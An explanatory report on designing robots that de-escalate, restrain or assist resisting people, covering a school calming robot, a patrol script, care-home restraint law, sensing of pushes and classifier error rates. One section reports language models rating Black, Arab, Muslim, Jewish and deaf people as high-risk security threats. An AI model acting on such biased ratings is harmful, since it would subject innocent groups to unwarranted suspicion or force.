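The closest thing to a real test of a de-escalation robot involved young children. Many American schools have a quiet room where an aide takes a child who is overwhelmed in class. Ramnauth's *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy* describes a month-long trial of a robot called RESET in such a room in New York City's public schools. RESET worked without an operator, greeting pupils from kindergarten to fifth grade and leading them through short activities such as deep breathing, drawing, storytelling and small talk. The aim was to calm each child and get them back to class sooner.

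*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the robot's software. Each activity had its own supervising program, which kept the robot's speech and timing within limits suited to that activity. A higher-level program decided whether the robot should speak, stay silent, stop an activity or switch to another. It relied less on the child's exact words than on signs such as long silence, repeated refusal and fixation on one topic. If the child kept refusing, the robot stopped prompting.

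The team mainly learned that a distressed child often needs less from a robot. Language models tend to answer everything at length, which further burdens someone already overwhelmed. The robot did better with shorter sentences, fewer questions, a slower pace and deliberate silence. Polite, open-ended questions that suited a calm child could unsettle an upset one. The robot also had to avoid unintended delays, because a late reply could seem dismissive.

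The robot sometimes had to interrupt a child who was stuck on a subject and move to another activity, which Ramnauth and colleagues call a "protective override". This robot can only talk, so a wrong interruption does little harm. Designers should not apply this idea to a robot with arms or spray, because they could then justify overriding any refusal by calling it "protective".

These are design lessons, and the 2026 paper gives no figures on whether children recovered faster. Ramnauth (2025) first presented the robot at a robotics conference that August, in *From Fidgeting to Focused*, which won a best paper award. The setting was also easy in some respects, because an adult had already brought the child to the room and nothing depended on the child obeying the robot. A guard robot usually arrives alone and is there to get something the person doesn't want to give.

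### A sequence for someone who will not leave

Suppose a man is sitting by the lift in a shopping centre's car park twenty minutes after closing. He is alone and calm, and staff want him to leave so they can lock up. A patrol robot with no means of force finds him, and an operator can see and hear through it. Before the robot speaks, the operator should check that he has to leave and that the exit is unlocked. If he seems ill, hurt or very young, the operator calls for help and does not ask him to leave.

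| Step | Where the robot stands | What it says | How long it then waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Arrive | 4 m away, to one side, with the path to the exit clear | Nothing | 10 seconds |
| 2. Greet | Same place | "Hello. I'm a security robot, and a guard can hear you. Are you all right?" | 20 seconds |
| 3. Ask once | Same place | "The car park has closed. Please leave by the doors on your left." | 30 seconds |
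| 4. Offer a choice | Same place | "You can go now, or take five minutes to phone for a lift." | 60 seconds, or the five minutes if he accepts |
| 5. Hand over | Same place | The operator gives a name and asks what is keeping him | Up to 3 minutes of conversation |
| 6. Call a guard | 8 m away | "A guard is coming to talk to you. I'll wait over here." | Until the guard arrives, in silence |
| 7. Leave | Out of sight | Nothing | Does not return without a new decision by the operator |

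If he ignores everything, the operator takes over after about two minutes. The operator should take over sooner if he asks for a person, gets angry or says something the robot can't answer. If he tells the robot to go away or walks towards it, the robot skips to step 7 and the guard takes over. The robot also leaves if no guard is available and nobody is in danger. The man then stays in the car park for the night, which is a nuisance but doesn't justify force.

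No trial has tested this sequence, and the evidence for its parts varies a good deal:

- **Keeping back and pausing (step 1).** ICAT teaches both, and the course reduced force in two randomised trials. Nobody has tested either technique separately or with a robot. The 4 m is a guess, meant to be close enough for normal speech and too far for the robot to seem about to touch him.
- **Greeting him and asking if he is all right (step 2).** This is inferred from human practice. Studies of polite robots suggest he will like the robot better, but not that he will leave.
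- **One short request, then silence (step 3).** The school robot's designers reached the same conclusion, without published figures in their 2026 account. The American police organisations' consensus policy also recommends giving people time to respond, when that is safe. The 30 seconds is a guess.
- **A choice (step 4).** This is inferred from human practice.
- **A human voice (step 5).** Laboratory volunteers protested less to a human than to a robot, which gives this step some indirect support. Nobody has shown that the advantage survives a loudspeaker.
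- **Giving up after repeated refusal (steps 6 and 7).** The school robot stopped prompting in the same way. Backing off to 8 m and leaving altogether are inferred from police advice on distance and from the low cost of retreat for a robot.

The script contains no threats. The operator can tell the man once that the guard may call the police, but only as information and only if it is true. The robot should also never repeat a request more loudly, because the man may have already understood and refused, and if he didn't understand, he needs different words. A later section covers how to tell whether he understood.

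The prisoner in the yard needs a faster version of the sequence, because another man may get hurt. The operator should speak from the start and send for a guard at once, without waiting for a second refusal. The operator should pause for only a few seconds at a time, and might offer the prisoner a choice between the bench and the door. Asking the other man to walk away may be easiest, since he probably wants to. If an attack begins, the operator should stop the sequence and turn to the decision procedure for force.

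Once the robot has let go of the nursing-home patient, it tells her in one sentence that it has stopped, and it doesn't ask again. A nurse agrees a new time with her, and she chooses which side to turn to.

Agencies could replace the guessed numbers with measured ones fairly easily. A robot can be set to wait exactly 30 seconds in a random half of its encounters and 60 in the other half, and to record the results. A police department would find it hard to make officers do the same. In low-risk places such as car parks, a few hundred encounters might show whether the longer wait gets more people to leave without a guard. The operator would need to be able to cut any wait short, and the agency should count complaints and signs of distress as well as departures.

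## When the resisting person is a patient

Care needs different rules from policing, partly because leaving a patient alone can harm her. If a care robot gives up when she resists, she may be left lying in a wet bed or develop a pressure sore. A patrol robot can give up on a man who won't leave a car park, because the worst likely result is a nuisance.

Police rules also rest on assumptions that rarely hold on a ward. American courts judging an officer's force consider how serious the suspected crime was, and a patient who pushes a robot's arm away has usually done nothing wrong. She may not understand what the robot is doing or why. Force against an attacker may also protect someone else, but a robot washing a patient is touching her for her own good. If it breaks her wrist, it has injured the person it was supposed to help without protecting anyone else.

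### Refusal and capacity

The legal effect of a refusal depends on whether the patient has capacity, the ability to make the decision herself. In England and Wales, she has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Carers must presume she has capacity until they have reason to think otherwise, and a foolish choice does not prove that she lacks it. Capacity also varies between decisions. A woman with dementia may be unable to manage her savings but able to decide that she doesn't want a bath.

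If a patient has the capacity to decide, her refusal ends the task. American hospital patients have an explicit right to refuse treatment, and English carers who continue after a refusal risk a claim for battery. The explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe protection from such claims and from prosecution, but this protection does not cover overriding a competent adult. According to *Law and Guidance in relation to restraint*, by London barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, carers must reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity for the specific decision and that the act is in her best interests.

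If the patient lacks capacity, her refusal does not automatically end the task, but carers still need a good reason to override it. Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a carer who restrains her must reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Because only harm to the patient counts, section 6 can't justify holding her to protect a nurse. Staff would need other legal grounds for that, such as the right to defend someone. Section 6 also does not normally let carers overrule an attorney or court-appointed deputy who has authority over the decision.

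In an emergency, staff sometimes don't yet know whether a person has capacity. The *Care Planning Tool* from Care England, an association of care providers, says they may restrain the person, as briefly and as little as possible, until they can assess capacity.

On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court changed the law on acceptance and objection in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, which reconsidered what counts as depriving someone of liberty. Depriving someone of liberty legally requires formal safeguards. Under the Court's 2014 Cheshire West decision, people who lacked capacity were deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they seemed content. Under the new reasoning, reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, courts must weigh all the circumstances. If a person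 has a basic understanding of her situation and shows that she accepts it, they should respect her view. In cases of serious doubt, they should not infer consent.

The ruling took effect immediately, and the health department has issued interim guidance, according to i-law's *Government issues interim guidance on Supreme Court judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". People who seem content may now be less likely to get formal safeguards.

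The ruling did not change the wording of section 6, but it gives signs of acceptance and objection more legal weight, and a care robot may have the only record of them. A robot's log with no recorded objections would be weak evidence that a resident is content, though a care home could be tempted to present it as proof. The Court recognised that some people communicate only through sounds or gestures, which a robot that detects only the word "no" would miss.

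Some human rights bodies reject any exception for people who lack capacity. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* (Whittington, Aluh and Caldas-de-Almeida, 2023) explains that the committee overseeing the UN disability convention regards all decisions made on another person's behalf as violations, which would prohibit involuntary treatment. The Council of Europe has called on governments to begin moving towards abolishing coercion in mental health care. Some professionals and patients reply that a complete ban is impossible with the services most countries have now. The exception is harder to give up for brief holds that prevent an immediate injury than for routine care that can wait.

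### How each rule defines restraint

Four sets of rules, two American and two English, define restraint differently.

| Rule | What counts as restraint | When staff may use it |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 42 CFR 482.13(e) | Any manual method or device that immobilises a patient or reduces free movement | To protect someone's immediate physical safety, on a clinician's order |
| US nursing homes, federal guidance | Anything on or next to the body that restricts movement and that the resident can't easily remove | To treat a documented medical symptom, on a practitioner's order |
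| Mental Capacity Act, section 6 | Using or threatening force to overcome resistance, or restricting movement | To prevent harm to the person, in proportion to that harm |
| Use of Force Act 2018, English mental health units | Contact or a device intended to restrict movement; a device must also be mainly for controlling behaviour | As a last resort, under the Act's guidance |

The American rules mostly depend on the restraint's effect. *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025) contains instructions for nursing-home inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets the homes' standards. It treats a beanbag chair as a restraint if a resident can't get out of it, even if staff only meant to make her comfortable. It also treats holding her down because she resists care as restraint.

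The *Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018* instead defines physical restraint by intent, as contact by which staff intend to prevent, restrict or subdue movement. This definition suits people better than robots, because a court would have to look for the intent in the carer who started the robot, the manager who chose its settings or the manufacturer. A robot arm that pins a patient through a software fault might not meet the definition. The Act's recording duty is also limited to force "by staff", meaning people. A hospital writing a policy for robots should therefore define restraint by its effect and treat everything the robot does as an act of the staff responsible for it.

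Section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also covers threats, so a robot that says "Keep still or I will hold you" may be restraining someone before it touches her. The Act's official notes give everyday examples of restraint, such as pulling someone away from a road or fastening a seat belt. Restraint is therefore not always wrong, but the carer needs a reason for it.

The government's guidance on the 2018 Act, *Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018* (2021), also describes negligible force, which is too slight to need individual recording. Its example is a flat guiding hand that does not grip and can be overridden by the patient at any time. Even this contact must be part of the care plan and have valid consent, or follow the Mental Capacity Act if the patient can't consent. Once the patient resists or says it hurts, the force no longer counts as negligible. A robot could apply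 this test by guiding with a flat surface and giving way whenever the patient pushes against it.

An earlier draft of the guidance used a person with dementia refusing personal care as an example of when force might be needed. The Royal College of Nursing (RCN), a nurses' union and professional body, objected that this was not an obvious case for force. The final version still mentions restraining patients who refuse personal care, but without naming dementia. The RCN's objection is sound because a wash can usually wait, and having a reason to wash someone does not by itself justify restraining them.

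### Who gives the order, and who watches

eCFR's *Condition of participation* reproduces the most detailed procedure, which federal regulations require American hospitals to follow. The text was current to July 2026, and its last listed amendment dates from 2019. Staff may use restraint only after deciding that milder measures would not protect the patient or others, and they must choose the least restrictive method that works. They may never use it to coerce or punish a patient, or for their own convenience. A physician or other authorised practitioner responsible for the patient must order the restraint, and staff must add it to the patient's written care plan.

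The time limits apply when staff restrain someone for violent or self-destructive behaviour:

- Each order may run for up to 4 hours for an adult, 2 hours for a patient aged 9 to 17, and 1 hour for a younger child.
- The practitioner may renew it for up to 24 hours in total, then must see and assess the patient before writing a new one.
- A physician, other licensed practitioner or specially trained nurse must see the patient face to face within an hour of the start.

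For other patients, hospital policy governs renewals. In every case, staff must end the restraint at the earliest possible time, even if the order has not expired.

The rule also prohibits standing orders and "as needed" orders. A program that holds a patient whenever she struggles is in effect a standing order, even if a doctor approved the software. A robot could alert a practitioner and display the patient's history, but it is not licensed to order the hold.

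Nursing homes need an order too, but in an emergency involving imminent danger, staff can obtain it while applying the restraint or immediately afterwards. The home must also document the medical symptom it is treating, the alternatives it tried and the planned release times. Relatives can't authorise restraint that the resident's symptoms do not require. If a family asks for a robot to keep their father in his chair, the home must still decide whether he has a medical need to be restrained.

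Hospital staff must learn to watch a restrained patient's breathing, circulation and skin, and to recognise positional asphyxia, in which the position of someone's body stops them breathing properly. A robot could help by measuring breathing and pulse continuously, which a nurse with six other patients can't do, but the rule requires clinicians or trained staff to monitor the patient. When a patient is both restrained and shut in alone, trained staff may watch by video and audio if they stay close by. The rule includes no video alternative for the one-hour assessment.

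There is also an engineering reason to keep a person watching. If the robot holding a patient is the only thing monitoring her, one faulty pressure sensor could make it squeeze too hard and report that nothing is wrong.

### What restraint does to people

Olaseni Lewis was 23 when he died in 2010 after police officers held him face down on a mental health ward in London. An inquest found the restraint excessive, unreasonable and disproportionate, according to *Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson. His family's campaign led to the 2018 Act, often called Seni's Law. Staff still held 3,436 people face down in mental health units in 2020–21, according to the mental health charity Mind, which described this as the most dangerous kind of restraint.

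Weight on the back of someone lying face down takes away the room their chest and abdomen need to expand. Struggling also increases the body's need for oxygen, and staff can mistake a struggle to breathe for resistance. English guidance therefore rules out planned face-down restraint unless there are cogent reasons for it. If it happens by accident, staff should let go or move the person into a safer position as soon as possible. They must never cover the mouth or nose, or press on the neck, rib cage or abdomen.

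That last rule is especially relevant to robot designers because many lifting aids support people by the trunk. The pad is comfortable enough when a patient leans into it, but it can press hard on her ribs if she fights the machine. The guidance also prohibits holds in which the person's own movement causes pain, except for an immediate rescue when a life is at risk. A stiff robot arm that stays in place while a patient twists against it could be such a hold.

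Longer restraint causes different injuries. In nursing homes, these include pressure sores, incontinence, weaker muscles, delirium and strangulation. *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* (Fernández-Costa, Gómez-Salgado and colleagues, 2020) reports blood clots in about one in ten psychiatric patients restrained with straps or similar devices, with the risk rising over time. It also cites post-traumatic stress in 25% to 47% of cases after seclusion or restraint, though many psychiatric patients already have a history of trauma. These figures are a good reason to keep any hold by a care robot short, but they are a poor guide to the risk from a ten-second hold.

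The same review covers 21 studies of alternatives. It found the best results from training in de-escalation, regular assessment of the risk of violence, and broader programmes such as Safewards. One trial tested a short checklist that helps nurses predict violence. Restraint fell by 27% where nurses used the checklist and rose by 10% in the comparison group. But in a Danish trial of the checklist with 2,030 patients, a 45% reduction in the risk of violence could have been due to chance. Only three of the 21 studies were randomised trials. The review supports trying alternatives first, but it left out dementia, so it does not show which ones work for a patient with dementia who resists being washed.

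Staff often justify restraining older people as a way to prevent falls. CMS rejects that reason because it says there is no evidence that physical restraints, including bed rails and movement alarms, prevent falls. People who fall while restrained often suffer worse injuries. A manufacturer that sells a robot to keep residents safely in their seats would need to show that the robot does better than these restraints.

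### Lifting arms, bed rails and doorways

Read literally, the nursing-home definition might cover every robotic lift, because a resident can't easily remove a lifting arm even when she is happy to be lifted. In practice, the clearest test is whether she refuses, as it is for force, because the guidance specifically includes holding down someone who resists care. American hospitals also exclude from their definition some methods of holding a patient so that she can take part in activities safely, but that exclusion is hard to apply to an activity she is refusing.

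Whether a bed rail is a restraint depends on who is in the bed. One resident may use a partial rail to pull herself up, while another can't lower a full rail and so can't get out. CMS treats the second case as a restraint, and in April 2025 it revised an example in which a home endangered residents by failing to recognise rails as restraints. A powered rail that rises whenever a sensor detects a resident getting up blocks her just as she tries to leave. A release button helps only if she can understand and reach it. A moving rail could also trap an arm or a head, so it should stop and lower when anything is in its way.

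A robot that blocks a patient's way through a door is clearly restraining her under the Mental Capacity Act, which counts restricting someone's movement as restraint whether or not she resists. The American nursing-home definition fits less well, because it requires something attached or adjacent to her body, and the robot may be several metres away. But if the robot keeps her alone in a room against her will, that is seclusion under the hospital rule, and hospitals may use seclusion only for violent or self-destructive behaviour. Under English guidance, a patient can be secluded even with the door open if a member of staff stands in the way, and the same should apply if a robot does.

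Sound alone can also restrain someone. CMS counts a movement alarm as a possible restraint if a resident stays still because she is afraid of setting it off. A robot that says "Please sit down" every time she stands could have the same effect.

CMS offers a gentler response to a common situation, in which a woman with dementia heads for the exit to meet her children off the school bus. Staff can walk with her and ask about the children without arguing over whether they are coming. A robot could also walk with her, as long as it calls a carer and doesn't crowd her to steer her away. The home would then not need a robot to stop her from leaving her bedroom, though a person might still have to stop her at a busy road.

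### The warning about authoritarian robots

In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, who study the ethics of robotics, warned that robot care could deprive older people of their liberty. They began with a robot most families would welcome, which warns a person of dangers such as a cooker left on. The robot might then turn off the cooker itself, and eventually it might physically stop the person from doing something it classed as dangerous. The Sharkeys called this a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics. They also feared that people would feel like objects if machines lifted and moved them without giving them control.

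One reply is that a robot may handle a patient less roughly than people would. CMS lists reasons staff give for restraining residents, including being too busy, being frustrated with someone who wanders, and wanting to teach a resident a lesson. A robot does not get tired or lose its temper. It can also lift a patient smoothly, where two tired carers might pull the person up by the armpits, and some people would rather have a machine than a stranger help them on the toilet. These advantages are plausible, but testing them would require comparing how robots and carers handle the same kinds of resistance.

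The reply is convincing about lifting but does not answer the Sharkeys' main concern, which is who decides. Even if a robot holds someone gently, there may be no good reason to hold her. Short staffing, one of the most common causes of bad restraint, is also a reason to buy robots. A home with too few carers could use a robot to keep residents in their chairs all afternoon, and visitors might not notice because no one would be visibly angry. It therefore makes sense to let robots do more of the lifting but have a person make any decision to override a refusal.

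The slope is also easier to avoid than the Sharkeys' argument might suggest, because turning off a cooker and holding a person require different permissions. A care home can allow its robot to warn people and switch off appliances, but forbid it to block or hold anyone. The risk is that the home will change that setting after an accident, when a frightened family asks for more protection.

### The half-finished transfer

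Even a robot that must respect every refusal can't always let go at once. Suppose a robot with two padded arms is moving a woman with dementia from her bed to a chair in an English care home. A carer stands within reach, holding a control that can stop or redirect the robot. The carer had asked the woman whether she wanted to get up, and she nodded. Halfway across, with her full weight on the robot's arms, she shoves one and shouts "Get off!" If the robot opens its arms, she will fall and may break a hip.

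| Time after the shove | What the robot does | What the carer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | Stops moving towards the chair; supports her weight without tightening | Looks for a trapped limb, pain or trouble breathing |
| 2–5 seconds | Prepares to go to the nearest safe surface | Says "We're putting you down" and chooses the bed or the chair |
| 5–20 seconds | Lowers her slowly, yielding to her movements where it can do so without dropping her | Keeps watching her breathing and face |
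| 20–30 seconds | Checks that the surface supports her, then opens its arms | Confirms that she is stable |
| 30 seconds–1 minute | Moves back 2 m and stays silent | Stays with her and asks what is wrong |
| 1–10 minutes | Stays back | Checks for injury and considers pain, fear or a need for the toilet |
| 10–30 minutes | Stays back unless the carer brings it in again | Assesses whether she can decide about getting up, and agrees what happens next |

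The times are illustrative, and a real home would have to test them with its own machine.

Once she objects, holding her in the air counts as restraint under section 6, because the robot is restricting her movement. The carer can justify it because the alternative is a fall. That justifies putting her down safely, but not finishing the transfer. If the bed is closer, the robot should return her to it, even if her breakfast is by the chair. The robot should choose the chair only if it is the safer or quicker place to put her down, or if she asks for it.

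The hold stops being necessary once the bed or chair supports her weight. Keeping the robot's arms around her for another minute to see whether she calms down would be a new restraint that needs its own reason. If she struggles so hard that the robot can't reach either surface safely, the carer should have it lower her to the floor, ideally onto a mat. This is undignified and means she has to be lifted again, but it is much better than dropping her.

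The robot does not need to judge her capacity during those first 30 seconds. A man with capacity who changed his mind in mid-air would also need the robot to put him down safely, though he should choose where if there is time. Afterwards, if the woman can decide about getting up and says no, the carer leaves her in bed. If she can't decide, the carer may try later in another way, but would need to show that using force to get her up was necessary to prevent harm and proportionate to that harm. Using force so that she doesn't miss breakfast in a chair would almost never meet that test.

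American nursing-home guidance is harder to apply to this case. Under it, falls generally don't justify restraint, but staff may hold someone briefly to give immediate medical care that a practitioner has ordered. Neither provision was written for a resident whom a machine is already holding in the air. The reading most consistent with the guidance's purpose is that the robot should put her down promptly, because that ends the hold as soon as possible. Continuing to the chair looks much more like holding her down to complete the care, which CMS lists as a sign of staff convenience.

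The carer should have planned for an objection before starting the lift. Agreeing to the lift does not mean agreeing in advance to force, so the care plan should specify how the robot will put the woman down if she objects. Someone should also stay within reach throughout, because a carer down the corridor can't see a trapped arm. Most importantly, the robot should pause just before her weight leaves the bed and continue only if she still seems willing. If she refuses at that point, the robot can let go, but a few seconds later she would be in the air.

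## Recognising resistance and its causes

A robot that pauses to check whether a patient is still willing needs a way to tell. Any rule that ties force to resistance also depends on someone or something first deciding that the person is resisting. Robots can detect a push fairly well but are worse at working out why someone pushed, and most of the systems described below don't include refusal among the possible reasons.

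### What a robot can sense

A robot arm can detect touch through its joints. Software predicts the torque (turning force) that each joint needs for the current movement and subtracts it from the measured torque:

external torque = measured torque − predicted torque

If nothing is touching the arm, the result should be close to zero. To filter out noise, *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) registers a contact only when the smoothed result stays above a threshold for several readings in a row. The pattern across the joints then indicates roughly where the contact is. Joint sensors can drift with wear, as *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) points out, so an old arm may register a push that nobody made. *TATIC* assumes a single point of contact, but a frightened patient may push with both hands. Pressure-sensitive skin on the robot's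 arm could tell the two hands apart.

Cameras pick up posture and movement, and microphones pick up speech. A patrol robot without arms has few other ways to detect resistance. Wearable sensors can add detail. In *WAFFLE*, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) put a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat so that a feeding robot could follow the diner's head movements, chewing and talking.

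Software usually detects a contact, locates it and classes it as intentional or accidental, and may then infer what the person wants, according to *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025). Rules on force also need to divide intentional contact into cooperative and opposing. A patient who knocks the arm while reaching for a glass has touched it by accident, one who leans on it to sit up is cooperating, and one who shoves it away is opposing it. Accidental knocks tend to be brief, while opposing pushes tend to last and to go against the arm's movement. These clues are rough, because a patient might push against the arm to protect a sore shoulder while still wanting to turn, or go limp because she has given up objecting.

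Weakness can also look like opposition. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability*, studied a wearable robot that helps people move an elbow and wrist. If the wearer's arm sinks below the planned path, she may want to reach lower, in which case the robot should change the path. Or she may be tired and need more help. The software treats persistent pushing against the robot as evidence of a changed intention (I). It treats a mismatch between muscle activity and the torque her arm produces as evidence of changed strength (C). It then works out how much of the deviation to attribute to intention:

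share = (I + b/2) ÷ (I + C + b)

The small constant b stops weak evidence from driving the share to 0 or 1. If I is 0.6, C is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the share is about 0.72. With almost no evidence either way, the software sets the share to one half. In tests on nine healthy people, the typical error in following the intended path was about 1 degree, compared with 2.3 degrees without this weighting.

An even split is reasonable for an exercise the wearer has chosen. It would be a bad default for a patient who may be refusing, because the robot would respond partly by helping to move her arm where she may not want it to go.

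### How often robots misread a push

Song and colleagues trained a robot arm to interpret brief pushes from a co-worker taking apart a desktop computer. A push could mean guide, give way, slow down, stop or switch to another target. The system's average F1 score was 0.904, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of real cases it catches. The system caught 88.9% of "stop" pushes. In rearranged workspaces, its average F1 score fell to 0.871.

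Those pushes came from people who wanted the job finished. The five meanings do not include "leave me alone", so the software would have to classify a refusal as something else, perhaps as a request to go round the other way. After a "stop", the arm holds its position until repeated taps restart it, so a patient slapping the arm in protest might set it moving again. A care robot should resume only after a separate action that nobody could perform by struggling.

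*Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that places food inside the mouth of someone who can't lean forward. It uses force and camera data from the first tenth of a second of contact to distinguish accidental bumps, the tongue guiding the utensil, muscle spasms and bites. The researchers trained it on 3,072 contacts from six people without mobility limitations. Its F1 score was 0.903 on people whose data it had seen and 0.872 on a person new to it. In a less controlled study, with new people and a modified robot, the score fell to 0.719, and extra training on each person raised it only to 0.772. These lower scores are a better guide to performance in a care home, where residents and equipment change. Thirteen people with severe mobility limitations later rated the robot well for safety and comfort, but their ratings don't measure whether it classified their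 movements correctly.

Padmanabha and colleagues' feeding robot estimates the seconds until the next bite and moves forward when the estimate falls below a threshold that the diner sets. This method works only if there will be a next bite, so a diner who has had enough needs another way to say so. Only the diner should be able to change the threshold, because a hurried carer could raise it to make the robot move forward sooner.

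Dressing robots can mistake a refusal for a caught sleeve. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) treats a force of up to 15 newtons (roughly the weight of 1.5 kg) as normal, 15 to 35 newtons as a possible snag and anything higher as hazardous. Above 35 newtons, the robot pauses and asks through a text chatbot whether the person wants to help, let it try again or stop. The limits draw on 28 trials in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve onto healthy volunteers imitating the stiff arms of stroke patients. A woman pulling her arm back could produce the same reading as a snag, and the robot might then look for a better route up her arm. The researchers tested the robot with staged snags and reports of pain, so the tests don't show how often it misreads a refusal.

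Cameras might give earlier warning than touch, but an accurate system does not always warn in time. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested three AI models that interpret images and text on 34,912 moments recorded by moving robots. Qwen was best at labelling scenes as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, but InternVL was better at early warning in several set-ups. The study covered navigation hazards such as collisions, but a robot watching for fights would face the same trade-off, because a correct label is little use once someone has been hit.

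### What looks like resistance but is not

Many people who seem to resist a robot have not refused anything.

| What may be happening | What the robot may record | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The person did not hear the order | No response | Show the request on a screen and wave |
| Deafness | No response, even to a louder order | Move into view; use text and gestures |
| Another language | A reply the software can't interpret | Use a translation or an interpreter |
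| Seizure | Stiffening or jerking, no reply | Call for medical help; do not hold the person |
| Spasm | A sudden, strong push | Yield to the movement, then ask |
| Panic | Grabbing, flailing or freezing | Stop talking and give the person room |
| Autism | Covered ears, no eye contact, repeated movements | Reduce noise and light; wait; ask someone who knows the person |

A person who stays silent may or may not have understood an order. The operator can check by asking for a small response other than what was ordered, such as "Raise a hand if you can hear me." A raised hand shows that the person heard and understood the request. Answering "I'm not leaving" shows that they understood the order too. If they look up but do neither, they may have heard only a noise, and the operator should try text or another language before recording a refusal. Some people can't see or read text, so the robot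 needs both speech and a screen.

### The toy gun

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) gives an invented example of a machine mistaking a game for a threat. People are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets, in an abandoned building. A bystander reports trespassers, and the police send a drone. The drone sees a woman shoot at a man with a rifle and fires a Taser at her.

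The drone correctly detected that a woman had fired something shaped like a rifle at a man, but not that they were playing. A sharper camera would not necessarily have shown this. Protective masks or a "victim" who laughed might have been clues, and the original call mentioned only trespassing. The drone could also have asked them through a loudspeaker.

High confidence does not rule out this kind of error. Colledanchise showed an image-recognition service a paper printout of a fire extinguisher, and the service labelled it a fire extinguisher with 94% confidence. Newer systems may not mistake that printout for the real object, but a confidence score for "rifle" still measures how much an object looks like a rifle, not whether anyone is in danger.

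People also mistake harmless people for threats. Colledanchise cites three Swedish police officers who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun, and an officer who fired towards an autistic man wrongly thought to be holding his therapist hostage. An operator is even more likely to mistake an object for a gun if the word "armed" appears over the video feed. It would be safer to show the software's label only after the operator has watched the video and recorded a judgement.

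### Unequal mistakes

Errors in recognising resistance may fall more heavily on some groups than others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which two language models, given the role of a security patrol officer, rated people as low, medium or high risk from a description such as "a deaf person". Mistral 7B gave "high" a probability of at least 50% for Black, Arab, Muslim, Jewish and deaf people, among others. GPT-3.5 gave it almost no probability for most groups, but about 50% for Iraqis. Both models are now old, and the prompts did not describe anyone's behaviour, so the figures do not predict how a current robot would act. The result for deaf people is still a warning, because they are also more likely to miss a spoken order.

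Newer models do better when the facts are clear. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models rank the urgency of emergency calls on a five-level scale. Most pairs of calls were identical except that one mentioned a detail such as Islamic dress or a suspect's race, while the gender pairs swapped a man for a woman. These details made little difference when the call made the priority clear, but they shifted the ranking systematically when the severity was ambiguous. Religious appearance had the largest effect, followed by gender and then race, and some details lowered the urgency. Gender bias was stronger in Mandarin and racial bias in English, so an agency should test a system in every language it will use.

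The models in that audit ranked written calls and did not control robots. But suspected resistance is often ambiguous, and a robot's camera picks up skin colour and clothing even if nobody mentions them. Bias can also affect how a robot moves. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) reports that a model can plan a robot's route unfairly when given details such as a person's age and background.

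*Humanoid Factors* (2026) calls for separate performance figures for different groups, where lawful. An average can hide differences between them. If a detector raises false alarms for 0.5% of one group and 2% of another, people in the second group are four times as likely to face a robot that has wrongly flagged them.

### Rare assaults and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector is usually wrong when it reports something rare. Suppose a patrol robot has 10,000 encounters, and 10 involve an assault. Its detector catches 99% of assaults and clears 99% of the other encounters. It will flag about 10 assaults (99% of 10) and about 100 harmless encounters (1% of 9,990). Only about 10 of its 110 alarms, or 9%, are right.

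| Assaults caught | Harmless encounters cleared | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The same 99% detector would be far more useful where assaults are common. If officers sent the robot only to reported fights, and half the reports were true, 99% of its alarms would be right. A second detector could also help on ordinary patrols. If its errors were independent of the first one's, about 91% of the alarms they agreed on would be right. In practice their errors overlap, because a toy rifle that fools one camera can fool the other too.

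When most alarms are false, a detector may therefore trigger actions that do little harm, such as slowing the robot, stopping its advance or calling an operator. Checking 110 alarms from 10,000 encounters takes 55 minutes at 30 seconds each, which is manageable. A detector should not by itself unlock spray, block someone's path or tighten a grip. When a force table allows spray only during an attack, a human who has watched the scene should confirm that an attack is happening.

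The arm that missed one "stop" push in nine should also have a stop control that bypasses the classifier, within reach of the patient and the carer. During a lift, either a push or the stop control should make the robot put the person down safely.

### When a person may resist a robot

Even when a robot correctly detects resistance, the person may be doing nothing wrong. A patient with mental capacity may refuse a wash, and a passer-by on a public street generally need not obey a security company's robot. The law is stricter about resisting the police. Many American states do not let people use force against an arrest by someone they know to be an officer, even if the arrest is unlawful, though they can be allowed to if the officer uses excessive force. A person facing a robot may not know that an officer is controlling it, so the robot should say who its operator is.

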